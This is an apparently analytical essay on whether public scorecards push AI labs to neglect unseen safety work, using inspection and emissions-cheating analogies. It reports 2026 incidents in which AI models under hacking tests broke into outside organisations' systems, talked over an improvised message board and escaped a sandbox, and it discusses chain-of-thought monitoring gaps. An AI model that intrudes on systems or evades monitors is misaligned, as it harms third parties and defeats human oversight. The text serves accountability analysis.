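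The inspection ratings were still informative. Chen and Dillender studied 5.6 million cases. Because sicker patients may choose different homes, they used how far patients lived from high-rated and low-rated homes to adjust for this. Going to a home with an above-median rating lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent. Every home may look better than usual during an inspection, but the better homes still tend to rank higher. The link with survival was weaker among homes that added more staff for the inspectors, so a ranking is less reliable when some organisations temporarily improve much more than others for an inspection.

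### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the Volkswagen scandal, cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third mostly met the limit but emitted about ten times as much on hilly roads.

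The two dirtiest cars passed the official test in a California laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The engineers had warmed up the cars before the road tests, so cold engines could not explain the higher emissions on the road. They also drove the second car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit on this trip but fell below the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed, so its emissions controls could work outside the laboratory.

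The engineers did not name the manufacturers and warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two dirtiest as Volkswagens. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars turned the full emissions controls on only during a test, and emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the limit. The software could recognise a test because the procedure was always the same. According to the official notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, it used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

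These measurements prove that laboratory results can be almost useless for predicting a car's emissions on the road, but not that the test made the cars dirtier on the road than they would have been without it. If nobody had tested diesel cars, Volkswagen would have had less reason to fit emissions controls at all. Of the three fields, only nursing homes provide evidence that judging some work publicly made the unjudged work worse.

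### When organisations play to the test

In all three cases, the people responding to the test knew what it would cover, and often when. Counties had a calendar, Volkswagen knew the laboratory procedure in detail, and nursing homes could read the list of published measures. But predictability alone doesn't always lead to gaming. The EPA also publishes the dates for monitors that run every third day, and Zou found a gap of less than 0.3 percent around those dates, too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps holding back production every third day is too expensive. If so, testing more often can help even if everyone knows the dates.

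An organisation also has little reason to rearrange its work for a check if failing has no serious consequences or if it is passing comfortably. A county that breaks the particle limit can lose federal highway money, and its factories face stricter rules, which would explain why the gap was largest in counties close to the limit. Chen and Dillender found that staff hours rose more during inspections in nursing homes that had poor earlier ratings or faced stronger competition.

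Finally, it must be easy to perform better when tested than when not. Zou found large gaps in areas with many wood product manufacturers, which ran at roughly 60 percent of capacity and could put off a job until the next day. Power plants are a major source of particles, but their presence did not predict large gaps, because many run around the clock and are expensive to turn up and down. Volkswagen needed only software to switch its emissions controls on and off. In nursing homes, attention to residents' quality of life was probably among the easiest things to cut, since families choosing a home could hardly see it.

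These conditions help explain why gaming can be common but small in scale. In Murez's *Study: Polluters sometimes game system to avoid penalties* (2021), a University of Oregon news release, Zou says that American air is as much as 60 percent cleaner than it was a few decades ago and that "overall, the system works pretty well". He favours automatic monitors that run continuously, and thinks fully random sampling dates would be impractical because staff have to collect and analyse the samples.

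### How far AI labs resemble these cases

Frontier labs can predict outside scrutiny better than the counties could. A legitimacy test made of checkable conditions is public by design, so a lab knows what it will have to show. The lab also knows when outsiders will look most closely, because it chooses when to release a model. It can assign extra people to safety testing in the weeks before a release and move them elsewhere afterwards, much as nursing homes raise nurse staffing around an inspection and then lower it.

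The consequences of failing are less clear. A lab that loses its reputation for caution may lose recruits and political goodwill, but a legitimacy test has no legal limit that triggers a penalty on a particular day. Zou's results suggest that the pressure would be greatest for a lab close to losing approval it depends on. It would be weaker for a lab that nobody regards as careful, because it has little reputation to lose, and for one whose reputation is secure enough to survive a bad review.

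If engineers at a lab put off replacing an old server or reviewing who has access to what, customers may not notice for years. But poor security can hurt the lab itself, because a thief who copies the model weights takes its most valuable product. Volkswagen had no comparable reason to limit nitrogen oxide emissions, which harmed other people. Labs therefore have a commercial motive to maintain security, but they may lack one for other work that outsiders can't see, such as checking whether a model used only by staff behaves as intended.

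The comparison is least useful for estimating the size of any effect on AI labs. Zou needed 13 years of satellite images and more than a thousand sites to detect a gap of 1.6 percent. Nobody could detect an effect that small among the dozen companies whose safety frameworks METR compared. Labs also change too quickly for Lu's method, which assumes that homes in different states followed similar trends before the report card arrived. Two labs may have similar security one year and very different security the next because one has hired a new team or begun training a much larger model. And outsiders have no equivalent of a satellite or a portable exhaust monitor to measure a lab's hidden conduct without its help.

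Evidence from nonprofit nursing homes suggests that being founded to make AI safe may not protect a lab from these pressures. In Lu's companion paper, the 1,035 nonprofit homes had fewer citations than the for-profit ones, but responded to the report card in much the same way. This matches the worked example of the multitask model, where a lab's own concern for safety did not reduce the loss of hidden work. Among the nonprofits, those that got more of their revenue from donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished measures, although only about half of the nonprofits had reported their donations. A lab that depends on admirers may also do worse on work that outsiders can't check.

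Chen and Dillender give some support to the more hopeful view, since for-profit homes raised staffing more for inspections than other homes did. But a frontier lab with outside investors has to earn them a return, unlike a nonprofit home, which can't pay profits to owners.

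## What public scorecards of AI labs measure and leave out

People who compare AI labs have to work mostly from what the labs publish. One prominent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The July 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China; and Mistral from France.

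### How evidence becomes a grade

The institute's staff first choose the indicators. This edition has 37 in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), governance and accountability (4), information sharing (10), and existential safety (4), which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. All but two come from the previous edition, published in December 2025.

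The staff then collect evidence, mostly from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and the press. In April 2026 they also emailed each company a survey about matters companies rarely publish. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, and three about internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The evidence goes into grading sheets that show the companies side by side on each indicator.

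Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the sheets and grade the companies in the domains they know best. Each expert gives a company one grade per domain and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. They follow a short scale. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive tests with independent review, and an F means there is no credible assessment.

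The institute converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averages the six domains, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing. The table includes scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier, for the seven companies that appear in both.

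| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D− | D | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
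| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | D− | F |

The letter grades are less precise than they look, because the institute evidently rounds scores down. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 and xAI missed a D− by 0.05. The pattern across domains is more informative. The three leading companies all got their best grade for information sharing, and every company got its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, in existential safety.

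Outsiders can read the grading sheets, but they can't redo the grading as Mushkani's rules would allow, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and the reviewers use their own weights.

### What the grades rest on

Going by their definitions, the 37 indicators depend on four main kinds of evidence. A few could be grouped differently without changing the overall breakdown much.

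| Main evidence | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Published text or public record | 21 | Safety frameworks, privacy terms, signing the EU's code of practice |
| The company's account of its own work | 9 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, internal monitoring |
| Outside tests of the model | 4 | Benchmarks from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety |
| Incidents and press reports | 3 | Safety incidents, military use, treatment of staff who raise concerns |

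Readers have to take the second group of indicators on trust, for example when a system card describes how experts tested whether a model would help with biological weapons. Outsiders can check the first and third groups, roughly two thirds of the indicators, without the company's cooperation.

The outside tests are the firmest evidence in the Index. One of them, Stanford's AIR-Bench, sends each model 5,694 requests and measures how often it appropriately refuses. Z.ai's model scored 0.94 out of 1, OpenAI's 0.93 and Mistral's 0.40. But these tests cover only the models customers can use. So does a newer scorecard, introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A lab could do very well on either while nobody monitors the model its own engineers use.

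Only three of the 37 indicators deal directly with what labs do out of sight. One covers whether a company has technical controls to catch misbehaving models during internal use. The other two cover how companies respond to safety incidents and what happens to staff who raise concerns, and they sometimes reveal executives' actual decisions. No indicator measures how well a lab protects its model weights.

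Some other indicators assess hidden conduct only through a company's written policies. The safety framework indicators include who may approve a release and what security a company plans. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, assigns a security level to each threshold of dangerous capability. A reviewer can judge whether the levels are sensible, but not whether the servers meet them. The indicator on dangerous-capability tests covers only models released outside the company, because the Future of Life Institute found too little transparency about internal ones. The bug bounty indicator, which covers rewards for people who report flaws, mainly concerns model behavior, not ordinary cybersecurity.

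The grading sheets cover security mostly after a public failure. Researchers found that DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone. Hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral. A company with equally weak security that had been lucky enough to avoid a public incident would have no security failures on its sheet.

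Executive decisions also tend to surface after a disaster. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. The company allegedly rejected the advice and banned the account instead, eight months before the attack. Outsiders would probably never have heard of this decision without the shooting.

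### The limits the institute admits

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of these limits. It says it designed the indicators around what companies disclose and focused on areas where it could find meaningful differences between them. It can't assess what labs spend on protecting model weights, so it looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. It can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved".

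Choosing indicators by availability is sensible for comparing companies, but their average isn't an estimate of overall safety. Suppose the institute could add security as a seventh, equally weighted domain. If Anthropic got an F for it and Google DeepMind an A, Anthropic's overall score would fall to 2.28, just below Google DeepMind's, which would rise to 2.29. Those grades are invented and extreme, but Stein-Perlman agreed with a reader that Google had the better information security, so leaving out security may well favour Anthropic.

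Critics also question who does the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This could make every lab's grades harsh, though it wouldn't obviously favour one American lab over another.

Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their model weights. Those companies' customers can add the safety controls they need, so Mistral could argue that testing the unmodified model is unfair. But Z.ai also publishes the weights of its leading models and had the best score on AIR-Bench, so publishing weights doesn't prevent a company from training a model to refuse.

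### What scorecards do with missing information

The Index treats missing information differently depending on the topic. If a company's documents don't mention tests for dangerous capabilities, the grading sheet records "Not Mentioned" and the reviewers can mark the company down. But if a company publishes nothing about releasing its weights or letting customers retrain its models, the default entry is that neither is possible, which counts in the company's favour. That default is fairly safe for weights, since a public release is hard to miss.

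Missing benchmark results are left out of the scoring. Meta's model had no results on any of the four outside benchmarks, so its grade for current harms had to rest on other evidence. Alibaba Cloud's model was missing one of six tests run by the Center for AI Safety, the one that measures how easily attackers can manipulate a model acting as an agent. Lower scores are better on these tests, and Alibaba's average on the other five was 56.3, ahead of DeepSeek's 60.2. The models from xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored about 90 on the missing test. If Alibaba's model had also scored 90, its average would have been 61.9, behind DeepSeek's.

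The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of evidence on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those labs. The absence of complaints may mean that staff are content or that they are afraid to speak.

Other scorecards avoid some of these problems by measuring something narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, and the institute used SaferAI's indicators for that domain. Such a rating can cover the document thoroughly, but it leaves out safeguards that a company uses and never mentions, and it can't show whether the company uses the ones it describes.

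The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford research centre published in October 2023 and again in May 2024, measures openness, so a company that reveals nothing deserves a low score whatever it does in private. This makes the score easy to interpret, but a lab could in principle earn credit for frankly describing terrible security.

AI Lab Watch is closer to the Index, since Stein-Perlman wanted to score what labs do to avert catastrophe. He gave no credit for strengths he could not document publicly, such as Google's security. The site has had no updates since September 2025, so it doesn't cover anything labs have changed in 2026, including the weakening of several commitments to pause. The institute still uses the site's list of safety research, with newer papers added.

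These approaches suit different questions, and a reader who treats them all as measures of safety will misread at least some of them. There are also better rules for handling gaps than dropping a test or letting each reviewer decide.

### Whether labs respond to the scores

The scores can shift labs' effort only if labs care about them. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He also pointed out that more than half the companies answered this time, compared with little or no interest at first. Tegmark has an interest in saying the survey has influence, but employees who want safer practices could plausibly cite a bad grade when arguing with their managers.

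Labs have little reason to boast about a C+, which may limit the reward for doing well. The only company reaction Axios quoted came from Mistral, which finished last and attacked the method. xAI had answered the survey for earlier editions but stopped in 2026, when it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers probably mattered less than xAI's image generator, which had produced sexualised images on a huge scale, including images of children. The 2026 edition was the first with a separate indicator for such safety incidents.

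The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores, so the institute has the least information about the companies its Index ranks lowest. Careful companies may be more willing to answer. Answering may itself also raise a company's score, because the institute counts participation as one of its indicators and gives credit for policies that companies share privately.

Six of the seven companies in both July editions raised their overall scores over the year. But since December 2025, four companies' letter grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. Small changes in score, such as Anthropic's gain of 0.02 and DeepSeek's gain of 0.10 over the year, may not reflect any change in the companies. The panel gained a member in 2026, and if all seven reviewers graded every domain, one who graded a full letter higher than the rest would add 0.14 to a company's overall score.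 Reviewers may also expect more of companies as their models become more powerful, so a lab could improve and still get a lower grade.

The clearest improvement is in the safety frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all updated theirs in April 2026. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and Meta's describes in more detail how its models could contribute to a catastrophe. These changes are consistent with labs responding to the Index, but there are other possible causes. The Future of Life Institute itself connects the fuller frameworks with approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe, and laws in California, New York and Illinois call for published frameworks. Reviewers also noticed a change of attitude at Meta after a leadership reshuffle.

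Labs have, however, reported less of the more expensive work. One indicator, already in the Index's December 2025 edition, covers human uplift trials, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without an AI model's help. Anthropic ran two such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for its successor, Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised one since GPT-5. None of the nine companies reported a trial for the model graded in July 2026, and none reported an independent review of its safety evaluations. Anthropic may have thought a new trial unnecessary, since it considered Opus 4.7 less capable than another model it had already tested. Even so, a lab determined to raise its grade would probably not have stopped doing work that the Index rewards.

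So the scores may be a weak incentive, at least for work that takes a lot of resources. If labs respond mainly where they can raise a grade with little effort, the most likely result is better documents. That would make the Index less informative without taking many people away from security. On its web page for the Index, the Future of Life Institute tells companies how to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Its first recommendation to DeepSeek and Mistral is to publish a full safety framework and governance structure, which a company could do without changing much else.

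Other recommendations on the same page would change conduct that outsiders can't see. For instance, the institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's internal safety advisers. Its reviewers also consider more than whether a company has a policy or has signed a commitment. Four companies without a framework of their own got slightly higher grades for signing general safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. Reviewers also marked companies down when their treatment of whistleblowers contradicted a good policy.

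None of these trends can show whether hidden conduct got better or worse. To learn that, the institute would need something like the inspection records Lu used for nursing homes.

The best argument for scorecards is that they can reveal hidden conduct. OpenAI said in its survey response that outside testers had finished their work on its model only after broad internal use had begun, and that it has the final say over what its system cards report about the testers' findings. These disclosures reduce the missing-evidence effect even if the labs don't change their behaviour.

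But the institute also criticised what OpenAI disclosed, recommending that the company assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. It made no such recommendation to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose sheets list the timing only as "not specified". In its summary, the institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this, although Meta's sheet records that outside tests there were finished before broad internal use. OpenAI still led the domain. Yet a company filling in the next survey might conclude that leaving the question blank is safer than giving an unwelcome answer, unless evaluators treat a blank as at least as bad.

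## How labs use unreleased models internally

A lab can start using a new model as soon as it works. Customers have to wait while the lab tests it, writes a system card and builds a product around it. In the meantime, outsiders may know nothing about the lab's best model.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most capable AI systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, mainly for commercial reasons. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable staff, and a model that can do part of their job helps to build the next model. The leading company can then extend its lead, which gives it a reason to keep its best model from rivals. Stix and colleagues think some systems may never be released outside the company.

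Labs already use their models for a lot of internal work. Google used AI to write more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei as saying that AI writes about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Amodei has also said that Claude, Anthropic's model, plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". The share of code a model writes is weak evidence of how closely people supervise it, since engineers may still decide what to build and check the result.

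The model that staff use can differ substantially from the one customers use, even if both have the same weights. Kwon and Casper describe companies giving their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot can't do on the company's servers. Some employees can rewrite the instructions that govern an internal model, so one person could make it cause harm, either deliberately or through carelessness.

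### What a test at release misses

Suppose a lab finishes training a model in January, lets its engineers use it from February, and releases it in June with an excellent system card. The lab will pass a legitimacy test based on that card, even if nobody checked the model for dangerous capabilities until May. Those checks can make the release safer, but they can't undo anything the model did before then. If the lab never releases the model, there may be no system card to judge.

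In January 2025, METR recommended that labs at least test models for dangerous capabilities before using them widely inside the company. It also wanted labs to forecast what their next models would be able to do, and to avoid building any that their safeguards couldn't handle. METR still considers tests before release necessary, because they can prevent customers from causing harm.

Testing an internal model once, early on, wouldn't be enough. A released model tends to change in distinct versions because customers want it to stay stable. Kwon and Casper point out that a lab can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems, with no obvious point at which to reassess it. Results from a February test may not apply to the model engineers are using in April.

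Outsiders do learn something about internal use, but mostly in general terms:

| Subject | What labs publish | What outsiders normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Models | System cards for released models | Which unreleased models staff are using, and since when |
| Permissions | Safety frameworks with general rules | What each model can read, change or start |
| Monitoring | Occasional risk reports that describe the monitors | How much activity the monitors miss |
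| Warnings | Some incidents, usually afterwards | Who reviews a warning, and whether that person can stop the work |

Outside testers rarely fill these gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that most testers can access the model but not the systems it works in. They can find out what the model can do, but not what it is allowed to do inside the company or what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. The paper therefore proposes putting assessors inside the labs.

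### The incidents of July and August 2026

In July and August 2026, three labs disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability.

In the first case, OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, around 11 July. They obtained a limited amount of private data and the login details for several internal systems. They also used four accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a comparison of the cases by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

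In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to several models, including a "pre-release" one more capable than anything it sold. A week later the company clarified that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. A test triggered by release would therefore never have covered the prototype.

OpenAI had published a post the same week about improving safety in models that work on long tasks. During the hacking tests, the company had deliberately left off the safeguards described in the post. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

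There had been warning signs inside OpenAI for weeks. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The people handling a security problem on 5 July didn't realize that models were using the board to communicate, and the company resumed its hacking tests after some repairs. No outsider could have known this at the time, and it is unclear how many people inside OpenAI could have connected these events.

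OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that three Anthropic models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. In the most serious case, a model got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another victim was a security firm that the model had no prior information about. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

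Anthropic had disclosed a related danger in an April system card. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the card described a model that escaped from a restricted environment and reached the internet after researchers told it to try. The first of the real intrusions took place that same month without anyone at Anthropic noticing. Anthropic could therefore be honest in the system card and still leave out the more serious event, because a lab can't disclose what it hasn't found.

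The company regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. This is a reasonable defence of the models, although one of them continued after recognising that its target was real. It is a weaker defence of the company, because critics also want to judge whether a lab runs dangerous tests safely.

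During cybersecurity testing, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reportedly altered the internal systems of a company that Meta didn't name. The case became public when Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed it on 5 August. The company had just launched its first coding agent, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It had also promoted Muse Spark 1.1 as its most capable model for practical coding and autonomous tasks, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

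Huo (2026), a reporter for NPR, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Two days after the confirmation, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask how its safeguards on internal models differ from those on public ones and who can approve a test with reduced safeguards. It also asked whether staff had watched the tests as they ran and whether anything similar had happened before. Meta promised a full retrospective, but Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, complained that the company wrote only fifteen words about the website its model had breached.

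Two of the three cases in these three weeks, Meta's and Anthropic's, are not independent evidence that poor supervision of internal tests is widespread. Both labs had hired the same testing firm, Irregular, which told Reuters that the same fault in its test environment led to both disclosures. The two cases do suggest that neither lab checked its contractor's work closely enough, and Anthropic admits that it could have reviewed its test records more thoroughly.

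The public also learned of all three cases partly by luck. Hugging Face happened to have good security staff, Anthropic happened to see a rival's announcement, and someone at or near Meta talked to a journalist.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default about every three months. Many other laws could also apply to internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public release.

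Kwon and Casper are less optimistic because a law can mention internal use and still miss much of it. They identify three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing systems, and officials' dependence on what companies tell them.

The first gap is in what counts as internal use. California's law and New York's similar RAISE Act both use terms such as "extensively" without defining them. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it develops and uses solely for scientific research. The summer's incidents fall close to the edge of that exemption. OpenAI's prototype was a research model taking a test rather than an assistant writing the company's code, so a lawyer might argue that the company hadn't deployed it, even though the break-in at Hugging Face would have been the same either way.

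OpenAI's timeline illustrates the second gap. The first message from one model to others appeared on 12 May, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came 68 days later, on 19 July. The episode could fit between two quarterly summaries. Neither state defines which changes to a model require a company to update its disclosures before the next summary is due.

The third gap matters most for outsiders. California's summaries are confidential, and companies don't have to include the underlying test data, so the summaries may help officials but can't help anyone else judge a lab. Kwon and Casper also note that neither state's law provides for independent verification. Even an honest summary can only cover what the company knows. For example, Anthropic could not have told California in May about intrusions it discovered in July.

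California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. New York will also make developers register, so officials will know which companies to watch but not which models those companies use. Illinois has since gone further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its law.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, adds only limited requirements for internal use. Signatories must write a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a general safety and security framework. Signatories must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide which changes are material. The code's most useful addition is that companies must report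 serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, even if they never release the model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed US federal law, would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights, but they could enforce its rules only once the company released a system to outsiders. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

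### Whether labs moved effort away from internal safety

The incidents are strong evidence of the missing-evidence effect. In June 2026, someone who had read everything OpenAI had published would have known less about the danger than the team that saw the warning signs in May. It is much harder to tell whether the effort-shifting effect also occurred.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sold models with safeguards that they didn't apply to the models they were testing. This looks suspicious because a lab that cared only about its public record would make the same choice.

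Testers have a good reason to switch some safeguards off. They need to know how well a model can hack to decide what protections the public version should have, and they can't find out if it refuses. This explains why the models didn't refuse, but OpenAI could still have monitored them. It has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and can alert staff without making the model any worse at the test. Nobody was watching the models because the company didn't run these monitors on the tests that led to the attack.

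OpenAI reports that before July it did monitor its models elsewhere, in many of its largest training runs and "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. Outsiders couldn't see that monitoring either, so the company was not simply neglecting whatever earned no public credit. It may have wrongly believed that the closed environment made the hacking tests safe, rather than decided that monitoring them was a low priority.

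The labs can also argue that internal and public safety are largely the same work. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI later found in tests that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI also estimates that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. If this is right, a lab that builds good safeguards for its customers has already done most of the work of protecting itself, and rewarding it for its public safeguards should also improve its internal safety.

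There are reasons to discount this a little. OpenAI's estimate is for the monitoring system it had in late August, after it had used hindsight to get better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the team that saw the warning signs in May didn't get the tests stopped. More importantly, building safeguards for customers probably makes internal protection easier, but a lab still has to switch those safeguards on internally, and outsiders can't see whether it does.

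Neither company has published how closely it supervised such tests before anyone scored the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether supervision got worse. It may not have changed. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025 with 40 exercises and has added more tests as its models improved. Supervision that was adequate for a weak model in 2025 could be reckless for a strong one in 2026, even if no engineers were reassigned. But labs also get credit on scorecards for testing for dangerous capabilities. If they ran more of these tests to fill their system cards and didn't add people to watch them, that would be a kind of effort-shifting.

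We can learn more about the labs' incentives from what they did next. OpenAI paused part of its training, moved staff to security and safety, and now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. Anthropic temporarily halted training and reorganised, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Both labs made these changes under public scrutiny, though any responsible company might react this way to a serious accident. OpenAI made its changes about two months after its own staff had seen the first signs of trouble.

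## How labs protect model weights and systems

Outsiders learned about the attack on Hugging Face because the company noticed and announced it. When someone steals a lab's model weights, there may be no victim outside the lab to report the theft. The thief copies a file, the lab keeps the original, and its products work as before.

A lab may not notice when hackers break into its systems. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* that most intrusions by the most advanced hackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

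The absence of publicly known thefts is therefore weak evidence of good security. Suppose a badly defended lab has a 20 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen, a well-defended lab has a 2 percent chance, and the public hears about one theft in ten. The chance of a year with no publicly known theft is then 98 percent at the badly defended lab and 99.8 percent at the well-defended one. Someone who initially thought a lab was equally likely to be either kind would, after five such years, be only about 52 percent confident that it was well defended.

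Labs can't publish everything about their defences, because the details can help an attacker. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to set traps for intruders, including fake model weights, according to its online change log (Anthropic, 2026). A thief who knew which files were fake would leave them alone. RAND accepts that labs have a lot of security information they can't responsibly share. So when a lab says little, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting its defences or has few of them.

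### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including password guessing, employee bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defined a security level for each group.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
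| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, elite outside testers |
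| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into a detailed standard for data centres.

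The levels are a rough measure. RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Strong security in one area also can't make up for a gap in another. If a lab has excellent software security but leaves a spare copy of the weights on a less secure machine, a thief can take that copy. RAND also warns that an overly prescriptive framework may draw a security team's attention away from its organisation's particular needs and towards the listed requirements.

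Outsiders mostly have to guess which security level a lab has reached. When Lisa Thiergart explained the levels in the talk *Security*, she offered only a personal estimate because "this is of course not publicly stated anywhere". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company met SL3 in July 2025. That may well have been true, but readers had little to check it against.

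### What labs publish about their security

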